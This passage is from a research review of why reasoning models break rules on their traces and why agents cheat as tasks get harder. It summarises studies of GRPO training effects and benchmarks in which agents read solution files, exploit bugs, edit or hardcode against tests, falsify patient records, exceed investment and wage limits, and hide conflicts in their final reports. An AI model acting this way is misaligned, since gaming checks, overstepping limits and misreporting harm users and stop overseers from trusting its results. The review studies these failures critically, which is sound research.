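On the training-signal account, models ignore a rule about capital letters even on easy arithmetic because their training seldom or never rewarded following such rules. A reward for correct answers can also train a model to break a rule on problems where following it makes a correct answer less likely.

### How the reward reaches the rule

DeepSeek trained its reasoning models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used form of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This method compares the rewards for several attempts at the same problem. *DeepSeek-R1* gives the formula that turns these rewards into "advantages":

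advantageᵢ = (rewardᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

The mean and standard deviation cover all the attempts at that problem. Training makes an attempt's text more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The whole attempt shares one advantage, so the punctuation in a successful attempt becomes more likely along with the mathematics.

Suppose the prompt forbids commas, and four of eight attempts comply. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. On an easy sum, all eight attempts are correct, so every reward equals the mean, every advantage is 0, and the model learns nothing about the rule.

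Suppose that on a hard problem, one of the four compliant attempts and three of the four attempts with commas are correct. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one gets −1. The compliant attempts average (1 − 1 − 1 − 1) / 4 = −0.5, while the attempts with commas average +0.5. Training now favours commas, even though the reward depends only on the answer.

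This result depends on how much accuracy the model loses by keeping the rule, not on difficulty alone. If two compliant attempts and two non-compliant ones had been correct, both averages would be 0. A rule that helps the model, such as checking the result, would get a positive average. The loss of accuracy also matters in the priority account, but here following the rule earns no reward in itself.

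The calculation also requires training prompts that contain the rule. DeepSeek's template for R1-Zero requires reasoning and an answer between tags, but it has no rule about commas or capitals. Training on such prompts can change how often a model uses commas, but it can't directly teach the model to disregard an instruction that never appears. It does indirectly make a rule that a user adds later harder to follow, because it strengthens one way of writing traces and tends to make them longer.

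### Training on ordinary mathematics

Fu and colleagues measured the indirect effect by training four Qwen2.5 models on mathematics and then testing them on MathIF, whose rules concern the answer. For supervised fine-tuning, they used 18,000 traces from another model, QwQ-32B, keeping only those that reached the correct answer. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO with a reward for correct answers. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B.

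| Training | Strict score | Lenient score | Accuracy on mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of these | 15.95% | 33.13% | 13.59% |
| Fine-tuning | 7.86% | 21.03% | 23.10% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 7.62% | 21.07% | 32.82% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 10.48% | 27.26% | 28.39% |
| Reinforcement learning only, with a reward for thinking markers | 14.52% | 32.50% | 24.80% |

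Fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning halved strict compliance and more than doubled accuracy. Fine-tuning caused almost all of the fall in compliance. Before training, the model satisfied every rule on 67 of MathIF's 420 problems. After fine-tuning it did so on 33, and after reinforcement learning on 32. Reinforcement learning without fine-tuning lowered the number from 67 to 44.

Training on another model's traces therefore did more harm here than rewarding correct answers. But the fine-tuning data had a similar bias, because Fu and colleagues selected traces by their answers, not by whether they followed the rules.

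A reward of 0.1 for using the thinking markers recovered most of the drop in MathIF scores from reinforcement learning. This is odd because few of MathIF's rules involve the markers. The scoring may explain the recovery, because MathIF's script also tests the reasoning trace when the closing marker is missing.

The other three models satisfied every rule on at most 10% of problems before training, so their compliance could not fall much. Eleven of their twelve scores fell after training, but by at most nine problems. MathIF therefore has only one large decline from training. OpenAI reports that compliance with rules on the reasoning trace falls quickly as models get more post-training, a term that covers both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

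### When training prompts imply a rule

The best-measured example of the advantage calculation's effect is a change in the language of reasoning. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) describes small models trained with GRPO on GSM8K problems in five languages. The models were supposed to reason in the language of the problem, but training rewarded only correct answers. When Llama-3.2-3B was trained on Ukrainian problems, its share of Ukrainian words fell from 83% to 0.3%, while its accuracy rose from 54% to 71%. The model sometimes switched to English during training. Its English attempts succeeded more often, and each success made English more likely.

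The researchers also varied the difficulty of the training problems. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B in Korean for 2,000 steps, either on GSM8K alone or on GSM8K mixed with harder problems.

| Training problems | Korean words on GSM8K | Accuracy on GSM8K | Korean words on MATH-500 | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.0% | 43.1% | 86.5% | 27.1% |
| GSM8K and harder problems | 14.5% | 47.5% | 2.1% | 46.7% |

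This fits the calculation well. If Korean and English attempts succeed about equally often on easy problems, the reward favours neither language, but if English attempts succeed more often on harder problems, it favours English. The harder problems also differed from GSM8K in subject and style, so some of the accuracy gain may have come from practice on more varied mathematics.

However, the model trained on harder problems also stopped using Korean on the easy ones. The training-signal account explains why a rule might be weak everywhere, but it does not easily explain erosion, where a model follows a rule on easy problems and breaks it on hard ones. To learn that pattern from the reward, a model would have to treat the two kinds of problem differently.

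The switch to English didn't always happen, either. Llama and Qwen hardly changed language when they trained on Chinese or Japanese problems. Llama stopped using Ukrainian but mostly kept Thai, while Qwen did the opposite. Chance may play a part, because a model has to produce some English before the reward can reinforce it. When the researchers made Llama's sampling slightly less random, its traces stayed 81% Ukrainian, though accuracy reached 66% instead of 71%.

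In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) found that a model kept reasoning in Greek when it was rewarded only for correct answers. Their models initially wrote none of 1,000 traces in Greek, even when the questions were Greek. After supervised fine-tuning, about 98% of traces were in the language of the question. They then trained one model further with the answer-only reward, and its Greek reasoning stayed at 98.2%. Probably almost every attempt was in Greek by then, so there were few English attempts to reward.

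But the fine-tuned models obeyed an instruction to think in English less than half the time. Instructions often failed to override their new habit of reasoning in Greek, much as they had failed to override the earlier habit of reasoning in English. Habit also seems important for other rules. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) found that most failures begin at the first token of the trace, before the reasoning could have used up any resources.

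### Rewards that include the rule

Developers can stop the drift by rewarding the rule as well as the answer. DeepSeek added the share of words in the target language, a number between 0 and 1, to the rest of the reward. If a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong answer with a trace entirely in the target language earns as much as a correct answer with a trace entirely in another language. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's paper on its first reasoning model, describes a bonus of 0.1 when the problem, trace and answer are all in the same language. In *R3S* (2026), a correct answer earns 1 only if the trace and answer are in the target language and meet some basic quality checks. A wrong answer that meets these conditions earns 0.1, and anything else earns 0.

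These choices matter more on hard problems. For each reward, the table shows the average advantage of the four compliant attempts among the eight in the earlier example.

| Reward | Easy problem | Hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for a correct answer | 0 | −0.50 |
| The same, plus 0.1 for keeping the rule | +1 | −0.42 |
| The same, plus 1 for keeping the rule | +1 | +0.50 |
| 1 for both together, 0.1 for the rule alone | +1 | +0.51 |

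The bonus of 0.1 is large enough to favor compliance on the easy problem but not on the hard one. On the easy problem, the bonus is the only difference between the attempts' rewards, and dividing by the standard deviation turns it into a full point of advantage. On the hard problem, compliant attempts succeed 25% of the time and the others 75%, so the bonus would have to exceed 0.5 to make compliance worthwhile.

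A small bonus could therefore teach a model to keep a rule on easy problems and drop it on hard ones, as long as the model can tell them apart. A reward for answers alone doesn't easily produce this pattern of erosion. The bonus's effect is only a prediction from the formula, and testing it would take training runs that are identical except for the size of the bonus.

*Magistral* reports that with Mistral's small bonus, the model closely followed the user's language and performed just as well on reasoning tasks. By the formula, this suggests that reasoning in the user's language lowered the model's accuracy by less than ten percentage points on most training problems. That is plausible, since Mistral translated its problems only into widely used languages such as French and Chinese.

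DeepSeek tested its language-consistency reward on a 7-billion-parameter model. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. With it, the language stayed stable, and performance was about the same in mathematics and slightly worse in coding. The drop in performance was clearer for Llama, where a similar reward kept the traces in Ukrainian but noticeably reduced the gain in accuracy.

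Prompts can also force the language of the trace, but they can lower accuracy. *LANG* (2026) reports that prompting raised the language consistency of Qwen2.5-3B from 23.3% to 85.1% but lowered its accuracy by 11.3%. *Show Your Work in Swahili* (2026) cites the same trade-off as a reason to train the trace directly. It also describes a medical reasoning model, trained in 13 languages, whose language reward covered only the final answer and so did not constrain the language of the trace.

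Requiring the trace to be in a particular language hurts performance unusually badly, because a model may reason better in English. The size of this effect is therefore a poor guide to the effect of rules about commas or capital letters, which should interfere less with the mathematics.

### Training models to keep the rules

If models break rules on the trace because they weren't trained to follow them, the right training should fix the problem. Kwon and colleagues tried this with GPT-OSS-20B. They rewrote the model's own traces to follow ReasonIF's six kinds of rule, using simple programs for rules such as capitals and GPT-4o for language and length. Supervised fine-tuning on 238 of these examples raised compliance from 0.11 to 0.27, while accuracy fell from 0.77 to 0.73.

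Compliance with the capital-letters rule rose from 0 to 0.35, but compliance with the word limit fell. With 715 more examples, overall compliance reached 0.44 and compliance with the word limit recovered, but accuracy dropped to 0.68. That amounts to about 99 more compliant traces and 27 fewer correct answers on ReasonIF's 300 questions. Kwon and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy to training prompts that differed from the test questions, so following rules didn't necessarily cause it.

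A similar amount of training improves compliance less when the rules are unfamiliar. Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) fine-tuned four reasoning models on 240 examples each and tested them on different rules about the trace. Average compliance rose from 2.9% to 8.8%.

Yakovleva and colleagues got much larger gains by training models only on the places where they broke a rule. Their method starts with a trace by the model itself. An editor, which is a set of scripts combined with GPT-5, finds the first violation and changes as little text as possible. The model continues from the corrected text until it breaks the rule again, and the editor steps in again, up to ten times. Training then minimizes this loss:

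loss = −log P(corrected tokens | all the text before them)

The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to write the correction by itself. A second term in the loss penalizes changes to how the model writes the text between corrections. Corrections averaged fewer than two tokens.

In the offline version, the researchers collected all the corrections before training. In the online version, they kept collecting new ones from the model as it improved. They compared both with three other kinds of training, all starting from Qwen3-32B. The figures are percentages, averaged over three training runs.

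| Training | Compliance on ReasonIF | Compliance on new prompts | Compliance with unseen rules | Olympiad accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of these | 13 | 21 | 2 | 61 |
| Fine-tuning on whole corrected traces | 40 | 57 | 5 | 61 |
| Fine-tuning on whole GPT-5 responses | 92 | 97 | 63 | 43 |
| GRPO with a reward for compliance | 64 | 80 | 30 | 60 |
| Corrections only, offline | 87 | 97 | 68 | 57 |
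| Corrections only, online | 97 | 95 | 34 | 59 |

The online version raised compliance from 13% to 97%. Olympiad accuracy fell from 61% to 59%, but it varied by about two points between training runs, so the drop could be chance. The method also raised compliance on Nvidia's Nemotron model from 8% to 96%.

Fine-tuning on whole corrected traces is a particularly clean comparison with the offline version because it used the same traces. It reached only 40%. Suppose a trace of 2,000 tokens contains ten corrections of two tokens each. The corrections are 1% of what the model learns from when it trains on the whole trace, but all of it when it trains on the corrections alone. The rest of the trace is mostly text the model would have written anyway.

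Training on the GPT-5 responses taught the model the rules almost as well, but its olympiad accuracy fell by 18 points. The online version taught the same rules and lowered accuracy by about two points, so the rules can't explain the 18-point drop. Yakovleva and colleagues think the model lost some of its own ways of solving problems by imitating GPT-5's.

Rewarding compliance with a rule isn't always enough to teach it. In this comparison, GRPO rewarded only compliance, yet compliance with the JSON rule stayed at 0%. Qwen3-32B never followed that rule before training, and when all the attempts at a problem fail, they earn the same reward and every advantage is 0. The model also never followed the capital-letters rule at first, but GRPO raised compliance to 38% on average, with a standard deviation of 29 points across runs. Some runs probably produced compliant attempts early and others didn't.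 A correction avoids this problem by supplying text that the model wouldn't have written.

The unseen rules required the model to put a draft answer between tags, divide its reasoning into labelled sections, or compare two approaches before choosing one. The online version did best on the rules it had trained on but followed only 34% of the new ones, compared with 68% for the offline version. Yakovleva and colleagues suggest that the online corrections came to concentrate on the last remaining violations of the six kinds of rule used in training. Without the term that protects the rest of the trace, the offline version's compliance with unseen rules fell from 68% to 30%, while its compliance on ReasonIF fell only from 87% to 85%. Much of what the models learned was evidently specific to the rules in training, though all the successful methods also taught something more general.

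### What the gains imply about capacity

A fixed limit on capacity can't explain why Qwen3-32B originally complied so rarely. Training didn't change the network's number of layers, yet the model went from never reasoning in capitals to doing so in 96% of the traces that required it. The limit could still exist if training reduced the capacity needed to follow the rules, as practice does for people who combine two tasks.

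The published results are split by rule, not by difficulty, but compliance averaged 97%, so it can't have eroded much within ReasonIF as difficulty rose. About nine of the 300 traces failed. Even if all nine were on the 61 AIME problems, compliance on AIME would be 85%.

However, AIME problems may no longer be hard for this model. With the rules removed, Qwen3-32B answered 96% of ReasonIF's questions correctly even before the extra training. Judged by its error rate, almost the whole test was easy, yet the model followed only 13% of the rules. The difficulty of the questions therefore wasn't the main cause of those failures.

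The olympiad problems would be a better test of erosion, since the model fails about 40% of them, but Yakovleva and colleagues used them only without rules. Their results therefore don't show whether the trained model would keep a rule on problems it often gets wrong. They also don't show how following a rule affects accuracy, because both accuracy tests left the rules out. If the model reasoned in capitals on request but solved fewer problems as a result, neither accuracy figure would change.

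Easy problems are a sensible way to teach a model rules for its reasoning trace, but they leave the same gap, because the model gets no practice at following those rules on hard problems. *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* (2026) describes this kind of training, in which the researchers chose problems that weren't too challenging so that the models could concentrate on the instructions.

### Checking a draft against a rule

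Yakovleva and colleagues also trained Qwen3-32B to follow a more useful kind of rule on reasoning. The prompt set a rule for the final answer, such as a forbidden word or a limit on capitalized words. While reasoning, the model had to draft a response, check it against the rule, and revise it if necessary. Training raised the share of responses that completed this procedure from 0% to 92%.

On prompts with a single rule of a kind that appeared in training, the share of answers that followed the rule rose from 85% to 96%. On other kinds of rule, the share fell from 93% to 91%.

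The procedure failed mostly at the review step, where the model flagged and revised only 18% of the 631 first drafts that broke a rule. The model probably couldn't reliably tell when a draft broke the rule. Low priority is an unlikely explanation for most of the misses, because the rule was in the prompt and the review's only purpose was to check the draft against it. When the model did revise a draft, it succeeded 62% of the time, so the procedure repaired about 70 of the 631 drafts, or one in nine.

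## Do prohibitions give way when an agent's task gets hard?

Many safety rules concern an agent's actions rather than its reasoning. Agents cheat more often as their tasks get harder, and in several tests they cheated most when no permitted action could succeed. But in the tests that show the effect of difficulty most clearly, the agents were never told that the shortcut was forbidden. Some recent models also almost never cheated in the tests they took.

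### When the rule blocks the easiest route

Unlike a ban on commas, a ban on opening a file that contains the answer blocks the easiest way to succeed. An agent that obeys the ban gives up the difference between two chances:

loss from keeping the rule = chance of success with the shortcut − chance of success without it

Suppose a rule forbids a shortcut that works 95% of the time. If the agent would solve an easy task honestly 90% of the time, following the rule lowers its chance of success by 5 percentage points. The drop is 55 points on a hard task that it would solve honestly 40% of the time, and 95 points on one that it could never solve honestly. The rule and the shortcut are the same in all three cases, so difficulty alone increases how much the agent gives up by following this kind of rule.

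The effort a shortcut takes also matters. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) had models play the word-guessing game Wordle with the solution stored in a file. Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5 opened the file in every run when the prompt told them where it was, and in no run when they had to look for it. The other three models also opened it less often the harder it was to find. An agent might reasonably take directions to a file as permission to read it, so the 100% rate isn't clear evidence of rule-breaking.

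Four conditions can make an agent more likely to break a rule, and experiments often change several of them together.

| Condition | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Honest work is less likely to succeed, but it still can | A puzzle with more pieces |
| Impossibility | No permitted action meets the target | A test that contradicts the instructions |
| Incentive | Success brings more, or failure costs more | A threat to replace the model |
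| Repeated failure | Earlier attempts have failed | A program rejected ten times |

### Harder tasks with the same shortcuts

Roth and colleagues varied difficulty in three games. They gave the agents six guesses at Wordle in the easiest version and two in the hardest. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, they raised the number of disks from three to seven. In a sliding-tile puzzle, they scrambled the board with between 5 and 50 random moves. In each game, an agent could take a shortcut by opening a file that contained the solution or by exploiting a bug in the game's code. A program recorded every use of either shortcut, so the results don't depend on anyone's judgement of what the agent meant to do.

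Five models played each game ten times at each of five difficulty levels, for 750 games in all. Roth and colleagues found that the rate of cheating rose with every increase in difficulty for most models and games. Each rate is imprecise because it comes from only ten runs (if the true rate is 30%, the estimate has a standard error of about 14 points), but a rise across most combinations of model and game is hard to attribute to chance.

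The games get harder in different ways. The hardest version of Wordle allows only two guesses, so even a perfect player would usually lose. The same procedure solves the Tower of Hanoi with any number of disks, but the minimum number of moves rises from 7 with three disks to 127 with seven, so that game tests the effect of a longer task as much as a harder one.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) provides a cleaner test, covering 13 models on tasks such as searching a server log or training a small prediction model. The harder versions take more work to solve honestly but offer the same shortcuts. No model cheated less on them, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which never cheated on the standard tasks, cheated on 1.8% of the harder ones. Thaman suggests that safety training suppresses cheating only while an honest solution remains manageable. The direction of the effect is convincing, but a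 rise of 1.8 percentage points in one model is too small to be significant by itself, so it is weak evidence for such a threshold.

Thaman also compared two models that DeepSeek built from the same base. DeepSeek-V3, trained mainly on example responses, cheated in 0.6% of runs, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning, cheated in 13.9%. This result fits the training-signal account, although the models' training also differed in other ways.

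Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave nine models 20 real programming tasks, such as fixing a memory leak in the Linux kernel, and ran each model three times on each task. The test environment didn't contain the official fixes, so agents that searched for them found nothing. On 18 of the 20 tasks, at least one of eight models searched for the fix. None of them searched on the other two, which were very easy: correcting an email address in a copyright notice and adding a standard label to an image format.

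Gui measures difficulty by how much a task's score varied between attempts. A task that every attempt fails has no variation, so the measure picks out tasks at the edge of what models can do, which aren't necessarily the hardest. Gui also notes that on one of the 18 tasks, a fault in a build system, the searches were probably ordinary engineering.

None of these three studies shows an agent breaking a stated prohibition. The standard prompt in Roth's games explained how to play but didn't forbid reading other files, and Thaman's prompts contained only the task and the required output. The agents broke an unstated rule that most people would take for granted.

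### Telling the agent not to cheat

Roth and colleagues tested whether stated rules reduce cheating in a separate experiment with the same three games. One set of prompts only told the model to win, another added that it must follow the rules of the game, and a third forbade hacks and unintended behaviour. All five models cheated less as the wording became stricter, but cheating continued under the ban.

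A ban made less difference in *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026), where seven agents built prediction models from data. In one task, each record belongs to a source such as a user or a device, and the same sources appear in the training data and the public test. An agent can score well by looking up a source's earlier results, but this lookup fails on a hidden test with new sources. Prasad and colleagues counted a run as cheating if the final solution relied on a shortcut like this.

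Agents cheated in 60.2% of runs with the ordinary prompt and 54.0% with a rule against this kind of shortcut. GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the drop, falling from 62.2% to 37.8%. Four models showed no significant change, and DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated slightly more often with the rule.

The ban on "leakage" may have had so little effect because agents had to work out what it covered. An agent can obey a ban on opening a file by leaving the file alone. To obey the leakage ban, it has to recognize that predicting from a group's past average, an ordinary technique, counts as leakage in this case. Agents that didn't recognize this would have broken the rule without deciding to ignore it.

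More specific rules worked better in a small pilot for the same study, in which Claude had to improve another model's test scores. Claude cheated in none of the four runs with rules that named particular ways of cheating, such as training on the test questions, and in four of the five runs without them. The runs also differed in length and in the model Claude was improving, so this is only suggestive.

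BaitBench comes close to testing whether a stated rule weakens as a task gets harder. It used datasets of 100, 10,000 or 100,000 records, and honest prediction is harder with less data. With 100 records, an agent has 80 examples from which to learn how 50 measurements relate to the result. Agents cheated in 70.7% of runs with 100 records, 52.7% with 10,000 and 47.9% with 100,000.

The decline didn't appear in the task with shared sources, where cheating was most common. These rates also combine runs with and without the rule, so they don't show whether the rule had less effect on small data sets. The researchers could check this with their existing runs, because every agent worked with and without the rule at every size. Roth and colleagues tested their bans and their difficulty levels in separate experiments, so they couldn't do the same with their data.

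### When honest work can't succeed

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, October 2026) reports a study of 20 small programming tasks that no agent could complete honestly. Each task came with a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. For example, a program had to recognize palindromes while ignoring punctuation, but one test required it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". Ozer and Nti registered their hypotheses and main analyses in advance.

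In the prompt, the researchers told the agent to follow the specification, said the task would be accepted when all the tests passed, and prohibited changes to the test file. They counted a run as cheating if the agent edited the tests or wrote code that passed the faulty test. They ran each model 120 times.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Edited the tests | Changed its own code to pass the faulty test |
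|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 0 | 103 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 18 | 65 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 9 | 69 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 0 | 83 |

The first five models made up the registered study of 600 runs, and Ozer and Nti added Gemini and Kimi later.

The prompt's one plain prohibition held up well. Agents edited the test file in only 27 of 840 runs (3%), although the task was impossible. They departed from the specification far more often, in another 440 runs. The instruction to follow the specification clashed with the statement that all tests had to pass, and the prompt didn't say which took priority. The ban on editing the tests was also easy to keep, because an agent could pass the faulty test by changing its own code instead. The result doesn't show that the ban would have held if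 editing the tests had been the only way to pass.

Ozer and Nti then told the agents that the specification takes priority, that they should leave a contradictory test failing, and that reporting the conflict is an acceptable outcome. No model cheated in 280 runs with these instructions. In the matching runs without them, the five models that cheated did so 88% of the time. The new instructions clarified which requirement took priority, but they also gave the agents an acceptable way to finish, so the task was no longer impossible. The experiment can't show which of these changes stopped the cheating.

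Rising targets can also make a task impossible partway through. In *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026), eight models managed investments or set wages in a 30-period simulation. The researchers raised the performance target every ten periods. The investment agent was allowed to hold only a limited amount in one risky asset, and the wage agent had to pay at least the legal minimum. The table gives the percentage of actions that broke the rule.

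| Rule | Model | Periods 1–10 | Periods 11–20 | Periods 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment limit | Mean of eight models | 0 | 87.5 | 84.0 |
| Investment limit | GPT-5.4 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Investment limit | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 20 | 45 |
| Minimum wage | Mean of eight models | 0 | 0 | 43.8 |
| Minimum wage | GPT-5.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimum wage | Qwen3-Max | 0 | 0 | 100 |

When the target stayed at its starting level for all 30 periods, no model broke either rule. Ling and colleagues conclude that the incentive, not the difficulty of the task, caused the violations. The comparison rules out the passage of time as the cause, but the investment agents began to exceed the limit only once the target was too high for any permitted trade to meet. In the wage task, the final target of 2,200 yuan was below the legal minimum of 2,320.

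In the middle phase of the wage task, the target had become stricter but could still be met legally, and all eight models still paid at least the minimum. A stricter target evidently wasn't enough to make them break the rule. The fact that the target later became impossible to meet legally explains the timing of the violations better than the incentive to meet it does.

Another BaitBench task provides the strongest evidence that impossibility doesn't generally trigger cheating. Its labels were random, so no honest method could predict them better than a coin flip. Agents cheated in 16.3% of these runs, compared with 82.5% and 72.5% in the two tasks where honest prediction was possible. This may be partly because the task set no pass mark, so an agent could report a poor result without missing a target. The figure is also lower because agents often used the test labels to choose between solutions,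 which the instructions prohibited, but the judges counted this as cheating only if the final solution relied on the labels.

### Incentives, urgency and threats

Researchers have found it harder to isolate the effect of incentives than the effect of impossible tasks. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung et al., 2025) presents ODCV-Bench, a set of 40 workplace scenarios. In one, an agent must follow medical ethics while recruiting at least 50 eligible patients for a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 patients in the database qualify. One model, Minimax-M2.7, falsified the records of the other 25.

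Across 12 models, the share of runs with a serious violation ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. Four language models judged the runs, and no person checked their scores.

Each scenario has two versions. One orders the agent to reach the target, and the other only states the incentive for reaching it. Li and colleagues have results for both versions in 473 pairings of a model with a scenario. Models committed violations in 159 of these (33.6%) when ordered to reach the target and in 139 (29.4%) when given only the incentive, a difference of about four percentage points.

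The setting of the task made a much larger difference. In two of the scenarios, an agent analyses experimental data and checks whether the results pass a statistical threshold. Models manipulated the data in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal article, but in only 4.5% when preparing an application to renew a research grant. The two tasks require nearly the same actions, so difficulty can't explain much of that gap.

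Threats had little effect on cheating. Roth and colleagues told some models that they would be replaced if they lost, which hardly changed the overall rate of cheating, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated less when the stakes were higher. In Ozer and Nti's study, the three registered models that cheated did so in 67% of runs under a threat of shutdown and 68% without one. Ozer and Nti suggest that models may take such a threat as a sign that someone is testing them.

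Prasad and colleagues saw no clear cheating when they put agents under pressure in another pilot, in which the agents tried to improve how a small language model is trained. In some runs, the researchers told the agents that strong results were essential for a funding demonstration, and in others they set targets the agents couldn't reach. These were only a few runs, and the task was open-ended, so an agent could always find another honest adjustment to try.

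The effects are stronger when a task is both urgent and impossible to complete within the rules. Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, tested agents on travel planning, web tasks, tool use and a medical scenario. In the high-pressure version, an agent might have to get a traveller to Tokyo by 9 a.m. without flying, when the fastest train arrives five hours late. They scored adherence as the average share of rules an agent satisfied at each step, and success as the share of runs that reached the goal.

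| Model | Adherence, low pressure | Adherence, high pressure | Success, low pressure | Success, high pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.1% | 54.5% | 60.9% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2% | 46.8% | 66.3% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.8% | 32.8% | 12.2% | 11.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 43.1% | 39.7% | 48.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.6% | 32.2% | 13.1% | 9.2% |

All five models followed fewer rules under pressure, but only two succeeded more often, and one of those, Llama, improved by only two points. Jiang and Tang argue that capable agents give up safety in order to succeed, and GPT-4o's results fit that description. Gemini's adherence fell the most and it also succeeded less often, so if it was breaking rules to get results, doing so didn't help.

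In the Tokyo case, one agent booked a flight as an "exception" after finding that no train would arrive in time. Without the urgent wording, it again found no suitable train but declined the task. Urgency evidently mattered in this case, although it is a single example. The average scores combine urgency, shortage and impossibility, so they don't separate the effect of each. All five models are also old by the standards of late 2026.

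Some agents that refuse a direct request to break a limit will break it to meet a target. In separate one-off cases, Ling and colleagues asked agents to exceed the limit on risky investments, and all eight models refused every time. When the agents had only a target for returns, with no mention of exceeding the limit, two models exceeded it in more than 90% of cases. Training models to refuse harmful requests may explain the difference, since a target contains no such request.

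### What repeated failure adds

Repeated failure had a clearer effect than threats in Ozer and Nti's study. When the prompt added a history of failed attempts and criticism, cheating by GPT-5.6, Qwen and DeepSeek rose from 68% to 86%. However, the comparison they had registered combined repeated failure with the shutdown threat, and that combined effect wasn't statistically significant after they corrected for testing several hypotheses (p = 0.093). The rise to 86% is therefore promising but unconfirmed.

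The tasks were impossible in both conditions, so impossibility can't explain the difference. A history of failure could have given the agent evidence that honest work wouldn't succeed. It could also have made the agent treat passing the tests as more important, because the agent had been criticized for failing them.

Evidence from agents' own failures points the same way. Models in Gui's study typically tried to solve the problem first and searched for the official fix once they were stuck. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues also measured a rise in "task badness" as failures accumulated. In both cases, however, an agent that fails for longer has also worked for longer and had more time to come across a shortcut.

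Roth and colleagues had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row with memory of the earlier games. The models often played several games before they first cheated, and after that they almost always cheated again. The researchers call cheating "addictive", but there are simpler explanations. A model that has found the file once no longer needs to search for it. Also, the runs with earlier cheating come mostly from the models most inclined to cheat, so the repeat rate would look high even if cheating once had no effect on the next game.

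### Whether the agents had lost track of the rule

In Ozer and Nti's study, agents recognized in their reasoning that the test conflicted with the specification in 97% of the 467 runs with cheating, and in 34% they called their own approach a hack, hardcoding or cheating. So most of these agents didn't neglect the rule because it dropped out of their plan for the task, as people sometimes do. But only 30% of the final reports clearly explained the conflict to the user.

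Li and colleagues asked each model to judge its own runs afterwards. The models rated 247 of their 298 violations, or 83%, as unethical. These judgements are weaker evidence than reasoning written during the runs, because asking a model directly draws its attention to ethics.

The evidence from BaitBench is weaker still. Six of the seven agents showed awareness of the shortcut in at least 88% of the runs where they cheated, but awareness could mean only that they described it as a good method. DeepSeek V4 Pro presented the shortcut as a success in 77.9% of the runs where it cheated and explicitly questioned its validity in 1.1%. It had noticed the pattern in the data, but may not have recognized that using it broke a rule.

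Smaller models may fail for a different reason. Jiang and Tang had GPT-4o score how far each agent's reasoning justified breaking a rule, on a scale from 0 to 5. GPT-4o's own reasoning scored 4.6 and Qwen3-8B's scored 1.6. They infer that the small model forgot its rules under the load, while the larger ones reasoned that breaking them was justified. But the small model's low score could also mean that it is worse at writing justifications.

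### Models that kept the rules

Some models followed the rules under conditions in which others broke them nearly every time. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 runs of Ozer and Nti's impossible tasks, with or without pressure, and they reported the contradictory test in 238 of those runs. Claude Opus 4.7 had no serious violations in 80 runs of ODCV-Bench, but because the benchmark has only 40 scenarios, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 9%. In Gui's study, Claude Opus 4.8 made suspicious searches on only one task, where they were probably ordinary engineering.

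Some non-Claude models also behaved well. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-5 paid at least the legal minimum wage through all 30 periods, even when this meant missing the target. But GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 exceeded the investment limit in 90% to 100% of their actions once that target was out of reach. The same model can keep one rule and break another under similar pressure, so a single compliance rate is weak evidence of how a model will treat a new rule.

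Other results are similarly uneven. Across Roth and colleagues' full set of games, GPT-5.4 never opened a solution file but exploited bugs in 28% of its runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 opened a solution file in 1.8% of its runs and exploited bugs in 36%. In BaitBench, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest cheating rate of any model, at 76.1%, and the rate was still 73.3% when the prompt included the rule.

Newer models aren't reliably better at obeying prohibitions. Li and colleagues compared nine models with their predecessors on the same scenarios. The rate of violations fell in five families and rose in four, but only two of the changes were clearly larger than chance would explain, and both were increases. Grok's rate rose from 40.0% to 62.8% between versions 4.1 and 4.20, and GPT's rose from 6.3% to 21.2% between versions 5.1 and 5.5.

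The Claude models with almost no violations are newer than the ones that cheated often in BaitBench, so improved training could explain the difference. The tests also differ in how obvious the violation is. Falsifying a patient's record is obviously wrong, but predicting from a group's average can look like good statistics. Running the newer models on BaitBench would help separate these explanations.

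## What the accounts predict for safety rules

Findings about commas and capital letters may carry over to safety rules, depending on why models break rules on hard problems. Long reasoning, limited capacity or a preference for reaching the answer could weaken any rule. If the cause is a lack of training, the findings may not apply to the safety rules that developers do train models to follow.

### The argument for expecting erosion

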